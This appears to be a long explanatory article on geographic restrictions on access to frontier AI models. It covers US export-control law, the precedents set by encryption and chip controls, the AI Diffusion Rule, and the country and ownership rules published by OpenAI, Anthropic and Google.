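# Geographic restrictions on access to frontier AI

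## What is restricted, by whom, and under what law

Geographic restrictions on access to frontier AI are rules that decide by country, nationality or ownership who may use the most capable AI models. Some come from the companies that build the models, which can exclude customers through their terms of service. Others come from governments, above all the US government, since the leading developers are American firms. For several years the US government mainly controlled the chips that train and run AI. In 2026 it turned to the models themselves, as did the Chinese government. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes this government interest in release dates and user lists as a new constraint on the most powerful models, in addition to chips, data and engineering talent.

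### Models, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, uses nearly the same definition and notes that the benchmark moves. A model can drop out of the category when newer ones overtake it. The paper puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says other US companies such as Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

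After training, a developer owns a very large file of numbers called weights, which are the values the model learned. Together with the architecture (the design that arranges the numbers into a network), they make up the entire working model, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

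Most customers of the leading American AI companies never receive a model's weights or source code. They get hosted access, which means they send a prompt over the internet to the provider's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back.

Withholding a download is different from switching off a service. A developer can withhold weights only before releasing them. Afterwards, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone who has one can alter it, strip out its safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks) or pass it on. The provider of a hosted service can still monitor how people use the model, block an account or a country, or shut the service down within hours.

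For customers, hosted models carry a greater risk of losing access than downloaded weights do. A company that downloaded weights last year still has them, whatever the US or Chinese government does, while one that built its product on a hosted model has no copy to fall back on. The US order of June 2026 against two Claude models exposed this weakness for users around the world.

### The ladder of availability

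Between a model that never leaves its developer and one that anybody can download there are several intermediate stages.

| Rung | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer | Yes |
| Shared with a government | The developer and selected officials | Normally the developer | Yes, at a political price |
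| Open to approved partners | Organisations or people approved by name | The provider | Yes, one partner at a time |
| Generally available | Any customer in a supported country | The provider | Yes, by account, by country or for everyone |
| Open-weight | Anyone with the computing power | Anyone who downloads them | No |

Models on the first three rungs are restricted models. Even the "generally available" models on the fourth rung are available only in the countries that the provider chooses to support.

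Developers can widen access to a model over time. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages, and shared it with selected partners, to give people time to study each version before the next. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, treats the limited releases of 2026 more as a consolidation of this practice than as a break with it. Developers can also offer different levels of access to versions of the same model, with a guarded version for the public and a more permissive one for vetted experts.

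The third rung combines access for governments, for evaluators and for defenders. RUSI separates the three, and the distinction matters a good deal to other countries.

Government access lets a state inspect a model. The European Union has a published legal basis for this in Articles 91 and 92 of its AI Act, which let the EU's AI Office demand documents from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. In June 2026, the United States chose a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to models that cross a classified threshold before any other user. RUSI objects less to governments inspecting models than to criteria that outsiders cannot see.

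Evaluator access is for independent testers who check whether a model is safe and secure. They often need more access than paying customers, but there is no agreement on how much more. The EU's Code of Practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

Defenders are the security researchers and companies that use a model to find and fix security flaws in their own systems. Of these forms of access, only theirs puts the model to practical use. A government could have thoroughly tested a model that no bank or hospital in its territory could use.

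### Why hacking ability drew governments in

The immediate cause of the restrictions was concern about cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and the Center for American Progress traces the US executive order of June 2 directly to Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises the worry as being about models that can discover "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws nobody has yet reported or fixed) and write working code to exploit them.

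That skill is equally useful for repairing software and for breaking into it, so it matters who gets it first. If defenders get a model some weeks before everyone else, they have time to patch the vulnerabilities it finds. If attackers get it at the same time, they may exploit those vulnerabilities first, because many organisations patch slowly. This gives governments a reason to care about the order in which people receive the model, which they usually don't have with other products.

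The value of a head start at the frontier is debatable. RUSI stresses that an operator's skill and the software built around a model matter a lot, and cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The episode suggests that withholding the newest model will not stop capable attackers. But it is also an argument for monitoring generally available models more closely, so it hardly settles the case against restriction.

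The executive order gave officials no power to block a release. Its text rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials needed another legal basis for compulsion, and export control was readily available.

### US export control in outline

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations, and its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

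BIS's *Part 734*, the rulebook's chapter on scope, covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it now is, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence for something within that scope depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user, according to BIS (2024) guidance to industry. A licence is permission for a transaction that would otherwise be illegal.

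BIS does not regulate the export of published software and technology, meaning anything the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, for instance from an open website. On a plain reading, this exempts model weights that anyone may download. In April 2026 the regulations still contained a section on unpublished weights, left over from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration does not enforce.

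Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export." For example, if a laboratory in California shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a temporary visa, that counts as an export to India. Permanent residents of the US are exempt. For other foreign nationals, the destination is normally the country where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. Similarly, a German firm that passes controlled American technology to an Indian employee may be making a "deemed re-export" to India.

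BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that particular exports now need a licence, a requirement the company could normally look up in the regulations. If the company then makes those exports without a licence, it breaks the law and faces administrative or criminal penalties. In the letter, BIS specifies which items are covered and how it will judge licence applications.

An is-informed letter can cover items that were free of controls until it was issued. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS wrote to chip companies in 2022, some weeks before it published its general rule on chip exports to China. The lawyer in the headline complained that the items in such letters appear on no public control list and that treatment is uneven. The items are unlisted because the letters skip rulemaking, which also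 makes them fast. Treatment is uneven because each letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product may face no restriction.

These rules were not written with chatbots in mind, and it is unclear whether hosted access is an export at all. For years, BIS's guidance on cloud services suggested that it was not. In an opinion on cloud computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Its service was therefore outside the regulations, apart from rules against knowingly helping with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, and it did not have to ask about customers' nationality. A further opinion in 2014 held that using software in the cloud, without downloading it, involves no export of that software. Although these opinions answered particular companies about particular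 facts, as *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) cautions, an industry grew up relying on them.

The essay in the Harvard Law Review applies the same reasoning to AI, since a prompt and a reply transfer no weights or code. The best counterargument is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's abilities. If enough answers let a rival rebuild part of the model, access does leak technology. The essay responds that showing a foreigner object code (the machine-readable form of a program) is not a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. This comparison helps only with foreigners inside the United States, since sending object code across the border is an ordinary export. The main point still seems right. Existing rules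 fit hosted access badly, and the June 2026 order depends on a reading that Mayer Brown calls novel.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer power to regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes confirm powers an agency already has. On November 15 BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers, aimed at computing arrangements that run through data centres in third countries. The announcement concerns access to computing power and does not mention the use of hosted models.

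### Four ways to draw the line

A company or government that imposes a restriction has to decide how to determine whom it covers. Four criteria are common, and they can lead to different results for the same person. Suppose an Indian engineer who lives in Berlin and works for the German subsidiary of an American company wants to use a hosted American model.

If a restriction is based on location, a user's access depends on where she is, regardless of her nationality. If the provider supports Germany, for example, she can use the service there, but she would lose access on a work trip to an unsupported country until she returned. Providers can easily apply this kind of restriction by checking IP and billing addresses.

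Restrictions based on nationality are harsher on the Indian employee in Berlin. A ban on all foreign nationals would exclude her and her German colleagues, but not an American working beside them. Whether a ban on particular countries covered her would depend on how the US government classifies India, since for controlled technology she counts as Indian even in Berlin. Her employer may still be able to share technology with her if she is a permanent employee and the employer is itself entitled to receive the technology and meets conditions such as screening staff. If she gains permanent residency in Germany, she will normally count as German. An American green card would exempt her from the deemed-export rules. A company that sells subscriptions online cannot see most of this information, and BIS told cloud providers in 2009 that they need not ask.

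A third possibility is to restrict access according to who owns the customer. The US already does this for advanced chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* summarises guidance of May 2026, which confirms that a company anywhere in the world needs a licence to receive them if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Under a similar rule, the engineer would keep her access because her employer's parent is American. If a Chinese group bought the subsidiary, she would lose access without moving. However, the regulations class a company incorporated outside the United States as a foreign person even if its parent is American, so a ban on all foreign persons would cover both her and her employer.

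Last, the developer or a government can approve users one by one. Her location in Berlin, her Indian passport and her employer's American parent may all influence the decision, but none of them settles it. She has to find out whether her employer is on the list, whether approval of the parent company extends to its German subsidiary, and whether it includes employees who are not US citizens. This is the most precise of the four kinds of restriction and the hardest to plan around, because there may be no published criteria and nobody to appeal to. The other three can still apply. A provider can require an approved employer, a supported country and an acceptable owner all at once, and refuse her access if any one of these is missing.

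## Earlier export controls: encryption, chips and the AI Diffusion Rule

The US government restricted exports of digital technology long before frontier models existed. In the 1990s it restricted the export of encryption software, but it largely abandoned those controls within a decade. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of AI chips, with more success. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the chip controls to the whole world and added model weights, but it never enforced the rule.

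### Encryption and the 40-bit key

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, its main users were armies, embassies and banks, and the US government listed it with tanks and missiles on the US Munitions List, the State Department's register of arms. Exporters therefore needed a licence from the department. The National Security Agency (NSA) advised on licence applications. It intercepts foreign communications, so it had an interest in foreign encryption being weak.

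Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States, but the limits on exporting it became awkward once ordinary software, and then the web, needed encryption for shopping and banking. Under a 1992 compromise between the software industry and the government, mass-market products with certain ciphers could be exported after a quick review if their secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

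A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so there are 2^n possible keys. An attacker with no better method tries them one by one. There are about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible 40-bit keys and about 3.4 × 10^38 (2^128) possible 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker faces 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as many with a 128-bit key as with a 40-bit key.

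In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, answered a public challenge to decrypt a recorded session from Netscape's export edition. He used the idle time of about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to try keys, and found the right one after eight days. The same machines would have needed about 7 × 10^24 years to find a 128-bit key. The encryption that foreigners could buy from American companies was therefore too weak to protect against a research institute with some spare computers, let alone an intelligence agency.

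The rules also covered the publication of source code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, and the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme restrained it unlawfully, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case did not settle that code is speech, though people often cite it as having done so. A developer that releases open weights is in a similar position to Bernstein, who wanted to publish his work, but one that sells hosted access keeps its code and weights secret, so it would need a different argument.

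The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports over a little more than three years. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit keys, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to nearly all countries after a single technical review. Clinton's 1996 order is still in use as one of the legal authorities named in the AI Diffusion Rule (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

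By then the controls were mostly hurting American sellers. Phil Zimmermann's free program PGP had reached foreign users within days of its release in 1991. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it back into a computer in Europe. In 1999, Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Still, the policy partly succeeded from the NSA's point of view, because for most of the decade a foreigner who used whatever browser was readily available had an encryption key that a determined attacker could break.

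Many websites kept supporting weak, export-grade encryption after the rules that had produced it were gone, so as not to lose visitors with old software. Those rules had also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that a browser and a server use to agree on a secret key. In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker sitting between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for an export-grade key. Many browsers wrongly accepted the weak key, which the attacker could then crack in about seven hours with $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of websites with certificates that browsers trust were vulnerable, including the NSA's own.

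Two months later Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, a similar downgrade attack against another method of agreeing on keys. That method depends on a large prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of preparatory computing on that prime, the team could break individual connections in about a minute. American users were also exposed, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring weak keys for export. A provider could retire a deliberately weakened foreign edition of a hosted model on its own servers, but a weakened open-weight model would stay in circulation, much as the export ciphers did.

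### Chips, where there are few sellers

BIS rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of multiplications and additions per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by length puts different number formats on one scale. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, the figure given in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*.

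The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the Diffusion Rule, places a chip in the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This second test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could wire together in larger numbers.

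BIS arrived at this definition by trial and error. Its October 2022 rule also considered how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia soon made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that were slower mainly in that respect. In October 2023 BIS replaced that criterion with density. Nvidia then designed the H20, which stayed below the new thresholds, but in April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a licence too. Publishing a threshold encourages companies to design products just below it, but it also lets exporters plan ahead, which the recipient of an is-informed letter cannot do.

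The 2022 controls were aimed at China. In 2023 BIS extended them to other countries and, more importantly, applied the ownership test to companies with a parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai, for example, then counted as Chinese.

Encryption rules with the same aims had failed because customers could get encryption from other sources, which buyers of advanced chips mostly cannot do. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones. TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and three firms dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Chip controls therefore require cooperation from a handful of companies and allied governments, whereas the encryption rules would have required it from programmers worldwide. The United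 States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology or tools, under its foreign direct product rules. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory and more manufacturing equipment to the controls.

Export controls do not keep all chips from Chinese companies. BIS acknowledged in 2025 that Chinese companies had bought them through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed for chips, some of which may have gone to China. But chips cannot be copied, so a smuggler has to obtain and move each one separately.

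The US government has also loosened the controls by choice. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews exports of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China case by case. The Institute for Progress notes that both chips are one generation behind their makers' best. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require the Chinese buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

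Remote use was the large gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in Malaysia, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not count such rentals as exports in its opinions on cloud computing. BIS addressed this in an interim final rule, in force since November 19, 2026. (The rule uses "super intelligence" where older rules use "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology.) An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The test in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is where the customer has its headquarters, although Johnson's report puts the data centres themselves in embargoed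 countries.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 758 H200s. This threshold is low, because 758 such chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training BIS used in 2025 to define the most advanced models. So the rule also affects Chinese firms that only want to run models at scale. It exempts the recommender systems of shops and social media companies.

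Operators cannot easily stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS adds up data centres that are networked to work as one. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, and centres that already did so in November have 90 days to get one. Legally, however, BIS still controls the export or transfer of the chip, and treats the rental service as a reason to refuse it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that this narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without overturning it. Using a model hosted on a server in Virginia involves no chip shipment, so the rule offers no obvious way to control that use.

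The other main change requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. No licence is needed if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. BIS also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. This gives these governments a reason to police their own data centres, but it also makes their supply of computing power depend on how Washington judges that policing.

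### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration made the most ambitious attempt at a worldwide system. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. BIS sorted countries into three groups and granted exceptions by group.

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 partners, where companies could go on buying chips almost freely. Ten of the partners were members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland and the three Nordic members), and the other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained cut off. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial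 Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists them by name. All other countries were in a middle group, which included Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the remaining 17 members of the European Union. Eligibility also depended on ownership, so an Indian company's data centre in Frankfurt did not qualify for the German exception.

Each middle-group country had a cap of 790,000,000 TPP for all the advanced chips it could import from 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, and its H200 each have a TPP of 15,832, so the cap allowed about 49,900 of either chip. This is why most commentators spoke of 50,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country that bought only B200s would have reached its cap at roughly 22,000 chips.

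| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | About how many H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer and year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap after a security agreement with the US | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Approved company, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

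Small orders did not count towards the country cap, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes. Neither did chips for companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved as "validated end users". These companies had their own allowances, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. The allowances for companies from outside the first group rose every quarter, and BIS set them about twelve months behind the size of cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. Companies from the first group could apply for approval to build almost anywhere, provided they kept at least 75% of their computing power inside the group and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

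In exchange, approved companies had to report their chips twice a year, cut their dependence on certain Chinese suppliers, vet staff for ties to Chinese employers, undergo annual security audits, and build server rooms without windows. BIS could revoke the status if a company broke the terms, or if either government withdrew from the agreement it was based on.

BIS created a new classification for model weights, 4E091, which covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts this at roughly twice the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. BIS conceded that training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, but a developer knows the number before training starts. The threshold would have become outdated quickly. A middle-group country could have done 10^26 operations in about two months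 by putting its entire cap of about 50,000 H100s into one cluster and running it at 40% of peak speed.

Companies with headquarters in the first group could store such weights in most of the world if the facility met BIS's security standards. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to most other recipients. The rule also covered models trained abroad on American-designed chips, so a French developer using those chips had to follow it for its own weights. One security condition required operators to restrict an interface to a narrow set of functions if data could leave through it fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months. For a one-terabyte weights file, that rate is only about 63 kilobytes a second.

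BIS did not restrict hosted access. It reasoned that foreigners could benefit from the best American models over the internet while the weights stayed in secure buildings. It promised approved data centres that they could offer such access unless equivalent limits were applied to computers inside the United States. In June 2026, however, BIS restricted hosted access to two Claude models.

### Objections and rescission

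The cap would have mattered most to countries that hoped to host large data centres, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but it offended many others too. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that a country could double its cap by aligning with US chip controls, but the rule gave it no way to join the first group, which had no cap. This was a poor bargain for countries whose help BIS needed to stop smuggling.

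American critics worried more about lost sales. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts that seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary in April 2025 to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would drive buyers to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. The same argument had eventually prevailed in the encryption debate, but it was weaker for chips in 2025. Foreign encryption was already available in 1999, whereas China could not make enough good chips for itself. The senators may have had a better case over a longer period, since a country that expects to hit a cap in 2027 has reason to look for other suppliers in 2025.

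The controls on weights drew a different complaint. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls them largely symbolic, mainly because they exempted every published model, including all the open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and others. BIS exempted these because it judged that open models were less powerful and that their benefits, including research on safety, outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal it. The control therefore covered only closed models more capable than the best open one, and would have covered nothing if open models had caught up. "Symbolic" still seems too harsh, because the covered models include the ones that officials worry about most, but the control's value would have depended on how far closed models were ahead of open ones.

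On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. Morrison Foerster also mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The formal rescission came eighteen months later, in a November 2026 rule that deleted the country caps and the classification for model weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, handing over weights is probably a release of technology, so export law fitted weights better than any other part of AI. Yet when the Commerce Department acted against the two Claude models in June 2026, it used an is-informed letter rather than the dormant control on weights.

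BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, along with an exception for manufacturers. The five countries that need licences under the November rule were all in the middle group of 2025. The United States replaced a general system of published quotas with a shorter list of countries, each of which has to apply case by case. Most third countries are better off under the new rule, but those on the list no longer have a published quota to plan around.

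### What carries over to hosted models

| | Encryption software | Advanced chips | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users copy it? | Yes, at no cost | No | Not directly, though distillation can copy some abilities |
| How many suppliers? | Hundreds, in dozens of countries | A handful | A few at the frontier, more behind it |
| Can the supplier see how customers use it? | No | Hardly, once the chip is sold | Yes, prompt by prompt |
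| Can the supplier take it back? | No | No, but it can refuse further sales | Yes, within hours |

Hosted models are easier to control than chips on three of these points, the exception being copying. A customer cannot download a hosted model, but a rival can train another model on its answers, whereas using a chip does not let its owner make another. This kind of training, called distillation, is laborious, and the provider can watch for the enormous number of queries it requires. Copying PGP, by contrast, took a single download. If a closed model's weights were stolen, the model would immediately become as hard to control as encryption software.

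The comparison is least settled on the number of suppliers. Three or so American companies make the most capable models, a concentration similar to the chip industry's. Chipmakers are few because their machinery takes many years to reproduce, whereas a second-rank AI developer needs only chips, talent and time to reach the frontier. Developers outside the United States already offer models that are good enough for many purposes, and some publish the weights. If those models are close behind, the main effect of cutting off a country is that the American provider loses customers, as happened with encryption, but if they are far behind, the country is left without a comparable model.

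The provider of a hosted model can read or automatically scan every prompt, so it can see far more of how its product is used than sellers of encryption or chips could. An encryption company learned nothing about its customers' messages, and BIS has had to ask data centres to investigate who owns the firms that rent their chips. In principle, a model provider could keep serving a country and block only the dangerous requests, which neither of the older controls allowed. It is harder for the provider to tell who its users are. An account in Singapore with a Singaporean credit card may belong to a Chinese laboratory, and a prompt does not contain the user's nationality, which the provider would need to enforce a nationality rule. Foreign governments and companies may also dislike an American firm being able to inspect what their staff type.

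Neither case offers a real precedent for the power to revoke access. When Washington tightened the rules on chips, buyers lost future deliveries but kept the chips they had. Even under the November rule, a Malaysian data centre that loses its permission to serve a Chinese customer still owns working chips and can rent them to somebody else. A Malaysian company whose access to a hosted model is revoked loses the model that day, along with everything it has built on it. Revocation is therefore much more effective than a chip restriction and more tempting to use, because officials don't have to wait for old stock to wear out or persuade a foreign government to search warehouses. Foreign customers can see this too, and a supplier that can cut them off so quickly has to offer much more than a slightly better model to be worth depending on.

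## Country lists and ownership rules at the AI companies

AI companies were refusing service by country years before the US government ordered one of them to. OpenAI left China and Russia out of ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022, without any government order. The first US order of this kind came in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that the order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and that Anthropic called it disproportionate.

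Some early gaps in availability were not security measures. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* noted that Canada was missing when Anthropic opened its chatbot to 95 countries in 2023. Google's chatbot Bard was also unavailable there, but ChatGPT was available. Nobody regarded Canada as an adversary, so a missing country may just be one where the company has not launched yet.

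### Three lists compared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the places they serve. The table compares copies from spring 2026. Two of the lists cover the API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software use a model.

| | OpenAI, API | Anthropic, Claude | Google, Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the copy | May 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Countries and territories | 188 | 176 | 230 |
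| UN members (of 193) | 185 | 172 | 184 |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan and Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Ethiopia, DR Congo and Sudan | Yes | No | Yes |

Google has the highest total only because it counts territories separately, including the uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes the most United Nations members, by one country. All three companies include Taiwan but leave out China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba, as well as Hong Kong and Macau.

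US law explains some of the gaps that the three companies' lists share, since sanctions have long barred most business with Cuba, Iran and North Korea. It can't explain why the lists differ, because all three companies are subject to the same law. The US has no such embargo on China. The companies chose to leave China out, though Beijing's rules on chatbots would have kept them from serving the Chinese public anyway.

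Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits thirteen countries that OpenAI serves. Most have had recent wars or are under some form of US sanctions, and two, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, have more than 100 million inhabitants each. The list gives no reasons for the omissions, and OpenAI, which publishes no separate list of unsupported countries, doesn't explain its own either. Anthropic's list did not change between May and November 2026, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). Even in a listed country, a customer may not be able to get a model that the company reserves for approved users, or to afford one it sells openly.

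### From blocking traffic to tracing owners

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would start blocking their API traffic on July 9. Its terms already excluded these developers, but it had enforced that rule loosely. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies were offering discounts and technical help to developers who switched to their models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said nothing would change for its customers in China, so some Chinese businesses could keep using the same models through Azure.

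OpenAI's block depended on where traffic came from, so it did not affect a Chinese company's office in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* closed that gap for Anthropic's own models. It excludes companies controlled from an unsupported region wherever they operate, including any "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered there. No major US AI company had adopted such a policy before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. The rule resembles the ownership test that BIS had applied to chips since 2023, but no law required Anthropic to adopt it.

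The word "indirectly" matters when there is more than one layer of ownership. If a company in Hangzhou owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of a software firm in Munich, the Hangzhou company has a 42% economic interest in the Munich firm (0.60 × 0.70), which is below the threshold. But its 60% stake lets it choose the Singapore company's board, which chooses the Munich firm's board. In its sanctions rules, the US Treasury follows majority stakes down the chain instead of multiplying them. Anthropic's announcement contains no formula, but it bars any company whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region. The Munich firm fits that description, even if all its employees are German.

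Suppose the Hangzhou company sells part of its stake and keeps 45% of the holding company. If a single Japanese fund owns the other 55%, the Munich firm should qualify for Claude again. If thousands of small shareholders own it, the Hangzhou company may still control the holding company in practice. Anthropic would then have to look beyond the 50% figure to voting rights and board seats, which private companies often don't disclose.

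Anthropic restated the rule in a usage policy that took effect on November 12, 2026. It now covers companies that are majority-owned or controlled by people, as well as organisations, in an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The Russian business daily Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) adds that the rule extends to Claude on cloud platforms, which OpenAI's 2024 block did not cover. Employees of a company registered in an unsupported region are also excluded, even if they work elsewhere. Several Russian outlets reported this as a new ban, but Meduza corrected them, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

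As written, the 2025 rule applies to every region where Anthropic does not offer its products, although The Decoder describes it as aimed at countries that the US classes as adversaries. On a plain reading, a company in Nairobi with an Ethiopian majority owner could not have used Claude in April 2026, even though Anthropic's stated reasons for the rule have little to do with Ethiopia.

### Law, security and distillation

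Anthropic's terms exclude certain regions because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", and its announcement focuses on security. Anthropic argues that companies controlled by an authoritarian state can be forced by law to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their managers want or where their subsidiaries are. It also argues that they might then use Claude to build things for that state's military. Because the argument is about what a government could demand, a Chinese-owned company cannot rebut it by pointing to its own good conduct.

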